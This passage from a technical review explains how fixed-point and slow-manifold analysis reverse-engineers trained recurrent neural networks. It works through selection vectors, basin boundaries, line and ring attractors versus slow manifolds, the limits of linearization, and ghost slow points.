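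Every point that SCYFI returns is exact, and with enough restarts it will almost surely find every fixed point, but nobody knows in advance how many restarts are enough. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the search takes at most linear time under conditions that include a limit on the size of the weights. This limit also forces any two states to move closer together at every step, so the network can have only one fixed point. The proof therefore doesn't cover networks that store a choice between attractors. In experiments on a wider range of networks, SCYFI was much faster than exhaustive search, but these experiments measured the time to find one cycle or one known fixed point, so they are weaker evidence of how long it takes to find all of them.

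Listing every fixed point is feasible if the network's weight matrix has low rank, meaning that the units influence one another through only a few combined signals. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) shows that such a network can reach only some of the sign combinations. With 100 units and rank 2, at most 5,051 combinations need checking, compared with about 10^30 without the restriction. At rank 10, the limit rises to about 19 trillion. In a test on a network with 17 fixed points, an approximate method given the same amount of computation generally missed some of them.

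### Which inputs does the network store?

Once an analyst has a fixed point, its eigenvalues show how long deviations last. Its eigenvectors show which inputs cause lasting deviations and how these affect the output. Near the fixed point, an input x shifts the state by J_in x, where J_in is the matrix of partial derivatives of the update map with respect to the input. As Maheswaranathan and colleagues set out, the part that remains after k more steps is

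J^k J_in x = Σ λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_aᵀ J_in x)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ_a. The right eigenvectors r_a are the ordinary eigenvectors of J. The left eigenvectors ℓ_a are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the r_a. So ℓ_a determines how much of the input enters the memory, λ_a^k how much survives, and r_a where the surviving part appears in the hidden state.

The two kinds of eigenvector can point in different directions. Suppose J has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Its eigenvalue of 1 has the right eigenvector (1, 0) and the left eigenvector (1, 1). A push of (0, 1) moves only the second unit at first, but it becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and eventually (1, 0), so the network stores it in the first unit. A push of (1, −1) does move the first unit, but its dot product with the left eigenvector is zero, so it halves at each step and decays to zero. Someone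 who looked only at the right eigenvector would have wrongly predicted that the first push would fade and the second would last.

If the output is a weighted sum of the units, with weights w, a stored amount s changes the output by s(w·r). In the example, the stored value has its full effect when w is (1, 0) and none when w is (0, 1). Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that favourable and unfavourable words pushed the state of their networks in opposite ways along the slowest direction, while neutral words had little effect. The right eigenvector lined up with the output weights, so the stored total influenced the output.

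The same calculation could help analyze the network of the animal in the corridor. If the network stores the correct door along a slow direction, the left eigenvector should give different values for the two lights, and the right eigenvector should affect the steering output at the doors. These results would be evidence that the network stores a target and that the target influences the animal's actions, although only an intervention could confirm that influence.

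The results depend on which fixed point the analyst chooses. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) try to overcome this problem by training a second model alongside the network to supply the linear approximations. Training requires more computation as a result.

If the network instead stores the door in two attractors, their eigenvectors may be of little help in finding which inputs change the choice. The saddle between the attractors is more useful. Suppose the saddle has one unstable direction, and let ℓ be the left eigenvector for that direction. After a small displacement δ from the saddle, the sign of ℓ·δ determines which way the state leaves. States with ℓ·δ = 0 flow into the saddle, so they form the local boundary between the basins.

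### Finding the boundary between basins

Farther from the saddle, the boundary can curve, and the left eigenvector no longer describes it. The simplest way to find a point on the boundary is to take one state from each basin, simulate the network from their midpoint, and repeat with the half of the interval that contains the boundary. Twenty simulations narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original length, but they locate only one point, and runs that start near the boundary can take a long time to settle.

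Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, trained a separate neural network to approximate a function ψ that is zero along the whole boundary. They require ψ to grow exponentially as the state evolves:

dψ/dt = λψ, with λ > 0

A state on the boundary never reaches either attractor, and its ψ stays at zero. For the simple system dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1, one solution is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|. This ψ is zero at x = 0, where the basins meet, and its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches either attractor.

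In a 64-unit network that stored one bit, the learned boundary agreed closely with simulations along curves between the two attractors. Dabholkar and Barak also used ψ to find small pushes that would flip the bit. The shortest push they found was shorter than one aimed straight at the other attractor, which matters when designing a perturbation test. Their method works even when the boundary contains no fixed points. However, some solutions of the equation are zero throughout an entire basin, so the training needs extra terms to avoid them. There is also no proof that a good fit to the equation puts the boundary in the right place.

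In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2026), Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues build the boundary outward from a saddle. They start with the saddle's stable directions, run sample points backward into neighbouring linear regions, and fit the next piece of the boundary to the sample points. In a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options, the attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so the two choices were about equally resistant to disturbance.

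Running points backward requires an invertible update map, which Eisenmann and colleagues encourage with a penalty during training. A network that has already been trained may not have one. In the worst case, the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units, though they expect it to be much lower in the regions that trained networks use. If the earlier search missed a saddle, this method will also miss that saddle's part of the boundary.

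## What has fixed-point analysis explained about trained networks?

One of the method's first successes was Sussillo and Barak's analysis of a network that acts as a three-bit memory. The network has three inputs and three outputs, and each input-output pair must work as a flip-flop, a device that stores one bit. Each input is usually zero but occasionally delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output must take the sign of that pulse and hold it until the next pulse on the same input, regardless of what arrives on the other two.

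Training rewarded correct outputs but did not specify how the network should store the bits. The network's eight attractors, one for each combination of bits, form 12 pairs that differ by a single bit, and a pulse that flips a bit moves the state from one member of a pair to the other. The network has 16 saddles with one unstable direction, so some pairs probably have more than one saddle between them. Hand-designed networks that store eight patterns do not have these extra saddles.

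To test whether the network uses its saddles to switch between memories, Sussillo and Barak took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and raised the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small steps. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the new memory. This is better evidence than a map of the fixed points alone, because the explanation held for pulse sizes that never occurred in the task.

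The bits record the latest pulses. The pulses arrive at random and the outputs don't affect them, so the network has no outcome to work towards.

Sussillo and Barak also explained two networks that do more than settle into a few resting states. One was a 200-unit network that generated sine waves, with a constant input selecting one of 51 frequencies. Its state circled far from any fixed point, but in the middle of every loop they found a fixed point with two unstable directions, and the state spirals outward around it. In continuous time, the imaginary part of the eigenvalue there gives the speed of rotation, and it closely matched the required frequency in all 51 cases.

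The other network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could take a continuous range of values. It therefore had to store both values, and it did so on a two-dimensional surface of slow points. The state drifted along this surface over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds.

### Choosing which evidence to count

A network often has to ignore some of its input. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) studied this in two macaque monkeys that watched coloured, moving dots. A cue indicated whether the monkey should report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The monkey answered by looking at one of two spots, and the same dots could call for opposite answers under the two cues.

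In 1,402 recordings from single neurons and small groups of neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, motion shifted the activity by a similar amount whether or not it was relevant to the decision. The evidence on colour was equivocal in one of the monkeys. The irrelevant signal therefore seemed to reach the prefrontal cortex and be filtered out there, in the same circuit that added up the evidence.

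Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same problem to find out how one circuit could do both. The network received noisy motion and colour signals, plus an input that indicated the context, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the trial. When the sensory signals were off, the network had a row of nearly stable fixed points in each context, with a fully stable point at each end, one for each answer. The row approximates a line attractor, and the state's position along it represents the evidence so far. The two rows occupy different parts of state space and never exist together, because the context input moves the fixed points.

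In either context, both motion and colour push the state along the line at first, even though the network ends up ignoring one of them. How the state moves after the push depends on the left eigenvector, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. We can reproduce the effect with the earlier two-unit example. Its Jacobian, with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), represents the motion context, and changing the first row to (1, −0.5) gives the colour context. The line still runs along the first unit's axis, but the selection vector changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1).

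If a pulse of motion displaces the state by (1, 1) in the motion context, the displacement becomes (1.5, 0.5), then (1.75, 0.25), and ends at (2, 0), so the network has counted the pulse. In the colour context, the same displacement becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.25, 0.25), and shrinks to (0, 0). A colour pulse of (1, −1) shrinks to (0, 0) in the motion context and ends at (2, 0) in the colour context. The initial movement along the line was 1 in all four cases, so it can't be used to predict what the network will keep.

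At every point along both lines of fixed points in the trained network, the selection vector was parallel to the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one. Mante and colleagues tested the account by starting the full network at its fixed points and giving it millisecond pulses of motion or colour. The linear approximation closely predicted how the network's state relaxed after each pulse.

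When the network was retrained on strong signals without noise, where a brief look at the evidence is enough, it had a saddle between the two answers instead of a line. Its state moved quickly to one side or the other, but a selection vector still determined which input counted. Networks trained on the original task usually learn the two lines, but *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes solutions whose activity does not follow slow or fixed points.

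It is less clear how well this mechanism explains the monkeys' brain activity. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, but its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the dots were shown, whereas the monkeys' signals faded earlier. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later found that two kinds of linear model fitted prefrontal recordings equally well. One changed its recurrent dynamics with the context, as the trained network did, while the other relied on subtle changes to the inputs. The analysis therefore gives a convincing mechanism for the artificial network, but that mechanism is only one of at least two candidates for the brain.

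The running total in this network drives its answer, but the answer ends the trial and doesn't affect the network's inputs. The context cue is closer to an instruction about what to pursue. However, the experimenter supplies it as an input, so the network doesn't need to store it.

### Adding up a review word by word

Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the method from laboratory tasks to ordinary text with their review classifiers, which read one word at a time. Let s be the state's position along the line of fixed points, measured from a chosen fixed point. If we keep only the slowest direction, the linear approximation gives

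s(t+1) ≈ λ s(t) + ℓᵀ J_in x(t)

ℓ and J_in have the same meanings as before, so the last term is the amount the word x adds to the total. It is positive for "delicious" and negative for "mediocre".

The Yelp network has a time constant of about 1,000 words, so a word at the start of an average review retains about 84% of its effect by the end. The next two directions have time constants of about 100 words, which would leave 17%.

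Suppose "delicious" adds 1 and "mediocre" subtracts 1, with 50 neutral words between them. With a time constant of 1,000, the first word's contribution has shrunk only to 0.95 when the second arrives, so the two nearly cancel. If λ were 0.9, the first contribution would have shrunk to 0.005, and the network would classify the review almost entirely by its most recent opinion word.

This account requires the state to stay near the line. To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started a network from randomly chosen states it had visited and gave it no input. The state almost stopped moving within a few steps. They also found that the right eigenvector pointed along the line, so a word's lasting effect was to move the state to a neighbouring fixed point. Four network designs trained on three sets of reviews had almost the same arrangement, though a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp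 reviews also had an unstable oscillation.

Attracting fixed points can come from a network's architecture, so it helps to compare such findings with an untrained network. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* reports that the Continuous Thought Machine has attracting fixed points even before training, with a median largest eigenvalue of 0.05. Training had a clearer effect on the review networks. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in their hidden states, while the hidden states of untrained networks varied along many more.

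When Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized the network around the nearest fixed point at each step, the predicted next state was off by only about 10%. But the errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearized network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The task doesn't seem too hard for a linear model, since one trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM.

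A running total of good and bad words seems to account for most of the networks' accuracy. A simple classifier that counts words and ignores their order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 88.5% and beat all four networks. But a pure sum would misread "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the better networks had some further mechanism for such phrases, but had not found it.

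A high total here means that the review so far is favourable. It isn't an outcome the network tries to produce, and the total doesn't affect which word comes next.

The structure is harder to predict with more than two classes. Earlier work on sorting text into N categories had found attractors that formed an (N−1)-dimensional simplex, which is a triangle for three categories. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* looked for this shape in networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as finding a film. Instead, the networks had a few attractors and saddles, which varied with network type and size. Sentences still ended in separate outer regions of the state space, each aligned with the output weights for one intent.

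*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) extended the study to questions about flights, almost 74% of which belong to a single intent. The regions for rare intents were much less distinct. These networks represent their users' goals, so someone who found a region for "find a film" without knowing the task could easily mistake it for one of the network's own goals.

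### One network, fifteen tasks

The networks discussed so far were each trained on one task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on 15 tasks. Each task had its own cue, which stayed on throughout the trial. In MemoryPro, the network receives an angle as input, waits after the input ends, and then outputs the same angle. In MemoryAnti, it outputs the opposite angle.

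A network trained on MemoryPro alone stores the angle on an approximate ring attractor, which is a line attractor whose ends meet. The state can rest at any point on a ring attractor, whereas it keeps moving around a limit cycle. During the wait, the ring lies in directions that the output weights filter out. When a "hold still" input switches off, the ring tilts into directions that the output weights pass through, and the network outputs the angle.

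Driscoll and colleagues showed that this was one ring rather than two. They changed the input from its waiting value to its response value in steps of 5%, searched for fixed points at each step, and found a ring every time.

They used the same technique to move from one task cue to another. In a network trained on both memory tasks, the tasks share a ring, and the cue determines where the state enters it. While the angle is visible, the network has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The cue shifts the unstable point, so the state moves towards a different stable point in each task. The state then joins the ring at the position for the coming response. The ring therefore holds the angle the network will output, which in MemoryAnti is the opposite of the angle it was given.

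Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable structure of this kind a dynamical motif. In the 15-task networks, several tasks that require remembering an angle shared a ring, and two category tasks shared a pair of point attractors. A few tasks had parts that resembled no others and probably had their own motifs. Limited capacity did not seem to explain the sharing, since it also appeared in much larger networks trained without noise on only two tasks.

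Two experiments tested whether the motifs matter. In one, the researchers silenced a group of units that was especially active during delayed responses. Performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response, and the ring no longer tilted properly towards the output. In the other, they froze a trained network's weights and taught it MemoryAnti by adjusting only the input weights for a new cue. A network that had learned one task with opposite responses and another with a memory period learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as one that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not practised opposite responses learned it much more slowly or not at all.

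The method gives better evidence that two tasks share a motif than that they don't, because fixed points that change abruptly along one path between two cues might change smoothly along another. Driscoll and colleagues also accepted values of q as high as 10^-3, which allow a speed of about 0.045 per step, so some of the points they call fixed are slow points. Their tasks were also unusually convenient to analyze because, as *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* notes, the inputs are constant within each period of a trial, which lets analysts study each period as a separate system.

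Later work has used these networks as a test case and as a model for new designs. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) builds reusable computations into the design as separate modules, with a second network that selects among them. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) applies a more general measure, of how learning depends on the input, to a 15-task network. The measure varied between the memory and response periods, but proving that tasks share a motif would still require analyzing each task in detail.

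Whether a network reuses its dynamics across tasks may also depend on how it receives task information. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) compared two networks for controlling movement. One received a task cue and reused its dynamics across tasks, within a single set of directions in state space. The other used learned adapters instead of a cue, and its dynamics differed between tasks and occupied largely separate directions.

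The ring in the memory tasks comes closer to a stored target than anything in the earlier cases. During the wait, the inputs are the same for every angle, but the hidden state differs depending on the response the network will give. Silencing the units that support this memory also impairs the tasks that need it. Together, these results are good evidence that the network stores a planned response and uses it. But the network only has to produce the right output numbers, and nothing in the tasks can alter those numbers afterward, so we can't tell whether it would adjust if something interfered between its output and the result.

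### Recovering fixed points from recordings

All these analyses used the network's exact update map, which nobody has for a brain. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) try to infer a usable map from recorded activity. Their model assigns a short list of numbers to each trial, and a feed-forward network turns that list into the weights of a recurrent network. Training adjusts the lists and the feed-forward network until the recurrent networks reproduce the recordings. The analyst can then search the resulting networks for fixed points in the usual way.

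The MemoryPro task made a good test because its fixed points were already known. JEDI recovered a similar arrangement from a trained network's activity, with a central point for the start of the trial and an approximate ring for the angles. The fit accounted for 94% of the variance in the activity (R² = 0.94). This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the fixed points, since different weights can produce nearly the same activity. Jamkhandi and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by restricting the weights to low rank, but they have to choose the rank by hand.

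When JEDI was fitted to recordings from the motor cortex of macaques reaching from a central position to one of eight targets, the inferred systems had stable fixed points that clustered by reach direction. The neural activity arrived at these points as the reach ended.

The eight clusters look a lot like a set of attractors for eight goals, but they could come from eight slightly different systems rather than from one system with eight attractors. JEDI can generate different weights for each trial, and its fitted networks receive no external input. If signals from elsewhere in the brain differ between reaches, that difference has to be captured in the weights.

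The activity might also settle because the movement is over. Unlike the earlier tasks, a reach has an outcome that outside forces can disrupt, for example by pushing the arm off course. If the fixed point represents the intended spot, activity should still head for it after a push, while the muscle commands change to bring the arm back. Jamkhandi and colleagues did not test this.

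## Are line attractors real, or only slow manifolds?

Several of the explanations so far rely on a line or ring of fixed points to hold the evidence in the context task, the running total of a review or a remembered angle. A trained network almost never has an exact line or ring, because that requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point along it. The unit that adds its input to its old value meets this condition because its feedback weight is 1. With a weight of 0.99, a stored value of 1 falls to 0.37 after 100 steps, and with 1.01 it grows to 2.70. In both cases the only fixed point left is 0.

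### A line that a 1% change destroys

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* analyses a slightly richer example, in continuous time, with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w x₁]₊

The brackets []₊ turn negative numbers into zero. When w is 1, every non-negative pair with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point, so the network can store a graded value as the difference d = x₁ − x₂. After a disturbance, the sum quickly returns to 1, with an eigenvalue of −2. The difference keeps its new value because its eigenvalue is 0, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 in discrete time.

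Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens at other values of w. While both units are active,

dd/dt = (w − 1)d

Suppose the network starts with d = 0.2:

| w | Fixed points | d after 10 time units | d after 100 | d in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | one, stable, at d = 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | the whole line | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.01 | two stable, at d = −1 and d = 1, with a saddle at d = 0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1 |

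With slightly weaker inhibition, the network forgets, and with slightly stronger inhibition, it turns a small preference into an all-or-nothing choice. The three networks would be hard to tell apart over 10 time units.

Small random changes to all the weights, including each unit's feedback to itself, have the same two outcomes. Each end of the line has an even chance of becoming stable. If both ends do, which has a probability of 1/4, the network has three fixed points. Otherwise, it has a single stable fixed point. The probability that the line survives intact is zero.

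Unlike a line attractor, a ring attractor has no ends, so changing its weights leaves either stable fixed points alternating with saddles around the ring, or no fixed points and a state that keeps circling. In a six-neuron model of how fruit flies track their heading, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points. The number depended on the direction of the change in weight space, not its size, so making the change smaller slowed the drift but did not restore the continuous ring of fixed points.

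### Why the surface survives

The three networks in the table have completely different fixed points, but in all of them x₁ + x₂ settles near 1 within a few time units, and the state then moves slowly along the same segment. The general condition for this is normal hyperbolicity, which requires that everywhere on the surface (here, the segment), deviations off it die out much faster than anything changes along it.

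Suppose a small change in the weights adds a little velocity to every state. A strong restoring pull opposes the part of this velocity that points off the surface. With an eigenvalue of −2, the pull balances an added velocity of 0.02 at a distance of 0.01, so the surface moves by about 0.01 and continues to attract. Nothing opposes the part that points along the surface, because the eigenvalue in that direction is 0, so the state starts to drift. Neil Fenichel proved a general version of this. If a bounded, normally hyperbolic surface consists of fixed points, any sufficiently small smooth change leaves a surface of the same shape nearby. Trajectories on this new surface stay on it, but it need not contain a continuum of fixed points.

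*Back to the Continuous Attractor* also proves a converse. If the fastest drift anywhere on an attracting slow manifold has speed η, then a change to the equations of motion no larger than η can stop the drift and make the manifold an exact continuous attractor. So η measures how far the network is from this ideal. However, the proof changes the equations directly, and it may be impossible to get the same effect by changing the network's weights.

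The same speed limits the memory error:

average error after time t ≤ t × η

In the two-unit network with w = 0.99, d changes at a rate of at most 0.01, so a stored value can move by at most 0.1 in 10 time units. The value in the table moved by 0.02. This worst-case bound becomes useless once t × η exceeds the size of the surface.

Not every memory has to work like this. The paper gives four conditions under which a network that stores a graded value must be close to a continuous attractor:

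- Activity and memory content correspond smoothly and almost one to one.
- The stored content drifts at no more than some limited speed.
- The memory survives noise in the hidden state.
- The memory survives small changes in the dynamics, such as changes in the weights.

The correspondence gives a surface with the same shape as the stored variable, and the speed limit makes movement along that surface slow. The two kinds of robustness together make the surface attracting and normally hyperbolic. A network that passes a signal down a chain of units, with no real feedback, fails the first condition and can hold a value for a while without such a surface.

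### Slow rings in trained networks

To see which solutions training produces, the researchers trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units on two tasks. In one, the network received a turning speed at each of 256 steps and had to output its current heading. In the other, it received a target on a circle and had to output the target's position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps.

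The networks that learned the tasks had slow manifolds, most often a ring on which stable fixed points alternated with saddles. Fewer networks stored the angle in slow-moving cycles on a doughnut-shaped surface. At the end of a normal heading trial, the average memory error was within the bound set by the fastest drift.

When the researchers ran the networks for longer, networks that had performed equally well began to differ in accuracy. If a ring has four evenly spaced stable points with equal basins, every remembered angle eventually drifts to one of those points, and the error can reach 45 degrees. If the ring has no fixed points, the error can reach 180 degrees. Across networks, the long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

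These experiments support the theory for networks that must cope with noise. The researchers added noise to the hidden state during training, which rewards a network for pulling its state back to the surface, so the results are weaker evidence about networks trained without noise.

Architecture also seems to affect how slow the drift is. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which pooled activity divides each unit's input, as happens in many cortical circuits. On the heading task, the GRUs and LSTMs again mostly formed alternating stable points and saddles, while the new network had a flatter surface. On the delayed-target task, the new network's fastest drift was about 10^-3 to 10^-4, very slow but not zero. The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn that task, so their drift could not be compared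 with the new network's.

### Why an eigenvalue near 1 is not enough

*A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a general framework around the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. Eigenvalues alone cannot identify a graded memory, because they describe how the distance between nearby states changes, and a memory can fail while that distance stays the same.

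If every state on a ring moves by 0.01 radians per step in the same direction, neighbouring angles stay the same distance apart, so the eigenvalue along the ring is exactly 1. But the stored angle still drifts, and after 314 steps it is on the opposite side of the ring.

In *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, Mo (2026) works out the general case using the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby states separate or converge. The exponent is negative when a slightly broken ring has a stable fixed point, because the state settles there. If the ring has no fixed points, the state drifts around it forever and the exponent is zero, as it is for a perfect memory.

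### One equation for a hundred units

So the analyst needs to know the flow along the surface as well as the eigenvalues. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) obtain this flow without choosing a threshold for slow points. They use spectral submanifolds, a tool that engineers developed to simplify models of vibrating structures.

The slowest eigenvector at a fixed point defines a straight line through that point. In the linear approximation, a state on this line stays on it. The full network has curves that are tangent to the line at the fixed point and that trajectories do not leave. There are usually many such curves, and the single smoothest one is the spectral submanifold. It exists as long as the eigenvalues avoid certain exact integer relationships, and it can extend well beyond the region where the linear approximation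 holds. Using two slow eigenvectors gives a surface instead of a curve.

Other states approach the curve exponentially fast, so after a short time a single coordinate η, the position along the curve, describes the whole network. Marraffa and colleagues simulate the network, fit one polynomial to the shape of the curve, and fit another to the motion along it:

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

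This equation can have up to five isolated fixed points, whereas a linear equation has only one. It can therefore describe two attractors and the boundary between them, as the simpler equation dx/dt = x − x³ does.

They applied this to a 100-unit network trained on the context task of Mante and colleagues, who had described a line attractor. With the stimulus off, the states near zero, where trials begin, lie in the basin of one stable fixed point, and the dynamics near that point are much slower in one direction than in the others. The supposed line attractor is this point's slowest spectral submanifold, a curve that states reach quickly and then follow slowly towards the point. Because the movement along it is so slow, the curve looks like a line of fixed points. The stable fixed points for the two choices also exist with the stimulus off, but the network doesn't enter their basins before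 the stimulus arrives.

With the stimulus on, an unstable fixed point separates the basins of the two choices, and the state moves away from it along the curve towards one choice. Changing the relevant stimulus from negative to positive moves this boundary, so that the starting state near zero falls into the basin of the correct choice. Changing the irrelevant stimulus hardly affects the motion along the curve.

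The model fits well. With the stimulus on, the simulated trajectories were about 0.007 from the curve on average, and the average error in reconstructing them from the single equation was about 0.03. With the stimulus off, both averages were about 0.05.

As the relevant stimulus passes through zero, the boundary moves from one side to the other through four saddle-node bifurcations, all at stimulus values between about −0.015 and 0.020. Two each create a pair of fixed points and two each destroy a pair, which is how the stable point of the stimulus-off period appears and disappears. The two choice states remain throughout, and Marraffa and colleagues show that the slow curve does too, because it stays normally hyperbolic even when the fixed points on it vanish. The weakest stimuli used in training, ±0.009, fall within the range of these bifurcations, so two basins may be too simple a description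 for them.

In the original account by Mante and colleagues, the selection vector controls how far each pulse of evidence moves the state along the line. In the new account, the average stimulus sets the position of the boundary between the basins, and the answer depends on which side of it the state is on. At a stimulus of 0.036, the input directly pushes the state along the curve towards the wrong choice, but the state still reaches the correct one because it is in the correct basin.

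The new account is convincing for constant stimuli, which the fitted equations assume. But the task used noisy evidence, and adding up evidence over time would help a network average out the noise. Marraffa and colleagues extend their method to small noise, but their worked example covers only the period before the stimulus. If the network takes much longer than a trial to settle at the resting point, both accounts could predict its behaviour well, and the older one would be simpler.

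### A ring with one resting point

Marraffa and colleagues found something similar in the 15-task network of Driscoll and colleagues. During the memory period of MemoryPro, the approximate ring is a closed loop with only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. Trajectories run from the unstable point to the stable one along both sides of the loop. Near the stable point, deviations across the loop decay about 100 times faster than deviations along it, so the loop itself is robust.

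However, almost every angle stored on this loop would eventually become the same angle. The network performs well because it has to respond long before that happens. Marraffa and colleagues suggest that all networks with short-term memory share this mechanism, but one network is weak evidence for that, and the rings in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* had varying numbers of fixed points.

The fitted model can match the frequency of an oscillating network without matching its exact trajectory. For a network trained to produce sine waves, the model predicted a frequency of 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network. The trajectory error was much larger, at about 0.5, perhaps because a small error in frequency gradually puts two waves out of phase.

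### Holding a value or sliding towards an outcome

The two-unit network shows why this matters for finding goals. For all three values of w, q is below about 3 × 10^-5 everywhere on the slow segment. A search that stops once q falls below 10^-4, the loosest threshold Sussillo and Barak tried, would therefore return a similar line of slow points for each network, even though one holds a graded value, one gradually loses it, and one moves slowly towards one of two outcomes.

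Suppose an analyst finds such a string in the network of the animal in the corridor, running from a state for the left door to a state for the right. If there is no flow along the string, the network may be storing how clearly the animal saw the light, and a later process must turn that into a choice. If the flow runs outward to both ends, the choice is already being made, and a state just left of the boundary will end up at the left door's state. If the flow runs inward, the memory of the light is fading.

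To find out, the analyst can place the hidden state at many positions along the string, let it settle onto the surface for a few steps, and record its speed and direction. The network has to receive the same input as it does at that point in the task, because the flow can change with the input, as it does in the context network when the stimulus appears.

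## Where does linearization mislead?

Simulating how the state drifts from many points along a string takes much longer than computing a Jacobian. An analyst may therefore compute only the Jacobian, so it matters how far its predictions hold.

The main guarantee for linearization is the Hartman–Grobman theorem (Grobman 1959; Hartman 1960). It covers any fixed point whose Jacobian has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1 (and, for an update map, none equal to 0). Near such a point, a continuous change of coordinates turns the network's trajectories into those of the linearization, so the linearization gives the right number of stable and unstable directions.

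However, the theorem does not specify how close to the fixed point the state must be for the linear picture to hold. At the unstable fixed point of the one-unit memory, the linear rule doubles every deviation. Starting from 0.1, it predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, but the unit's values are 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85. Marraffa and colleagues add that the region where the linear picture holds can't contain a second isolated fixed point, so no single linearization can describe a choice between two attractors.

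The guarantee is also weakest for eigenvalues near 1, the ones that matter for graded memory. If we reduce the unit's feedback weight from 2 to 1.01, the eigenvalue at 0 becomes 1.01 and the two attractors move in to ±0.17, so the linear region must be narrower than that. At a weight of exactly 1, the theorem no longer applies. The linear rule then predicts that the unit will hold a value of 0.5 forever, but the actual value falls to 0.12 within 100 steps.

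Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the theory but think it has caused no major problems in practice. An analyst can check a particular network by comparing the approximation's linear term with the quadratic term it omits. Sussillo and Barak did this for their sine-wave network, and the linear term was at least twice as large for all 51 frequencies, even though the state circled far from any fixed point.

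### Ghosts

When the one-unit memory's upper fixed point disappears, it leaves behind a slow point, or ghost. At b = −0.54, a unit that starts at 0.9575 crosses zero after 42 steps. A search with a threshold of 10^-5 would still return the ghost, and because the slope of the update map there is exactly 1, an analyst who took it for a fixed point would wrongly conclude that it could store a value indefinitely.

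Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, derive a formula for this delay. They define a ghost as a slow point that attracts trajectories from every direction except the one in which the state drifts. Along that direction, the motion is approximately

dκ/dt = r + κ²

where κ is a rescaled position and r is the speed at the ghost multiplied by a measure of how sharply the speed rises on either side. If r is negative, there are two fixed points. If r is positive, there are none, and the state takes about π/√r to pass. In the example, the speed is 0.0036 and the other factor is 1.41, which gives r = 0.0051 and a delay of 44 steps, close to the 42 we counted.

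Researchers disagree about whether linearization is valid at slow points. Sussillo and Barak accept it wherever the linear term is larger than both the constant drift and the quadratic term, while Marraffa and colleagues reject it. Near a ghost, linearization can describe how trajectories approach from the sides, but it can't predict when they will leave. This is because at any local minimum of q that isn't a fixed point, the drift velocity is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian with an eigenvalue of 1, so to first order, a small displacement doesn't change the speed in the direction of drift.

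Trained networks do use ghosts. Dinc and colleagues trained networks to receive one of two cues and, after a delay, output which one it was. In a network with a weight matrix of rank two, training first produced an attractor for each answer, and the network answered too early. Further training produced a ghost for each cue, which delayed the answer until the right time. A permanent attractor would not have worked during the delay, because the network had to leave that state without any further signal.

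A network with unrestricted weights developed a ghost for only one of the two cues. For the other, it delayed its answer by following a curved path through state space. A search for slow points could find the memory of one cue and miss the other.

Long-lasting ghosts are hard to learn. In a one-variable model, *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) finds that the critical learning rate for a ghost shrinks with the fourth power of the delay, so doubling the delay makes that rate 16 times smaller. Ghosts may therefore appear mostly in networks trained on short delays.

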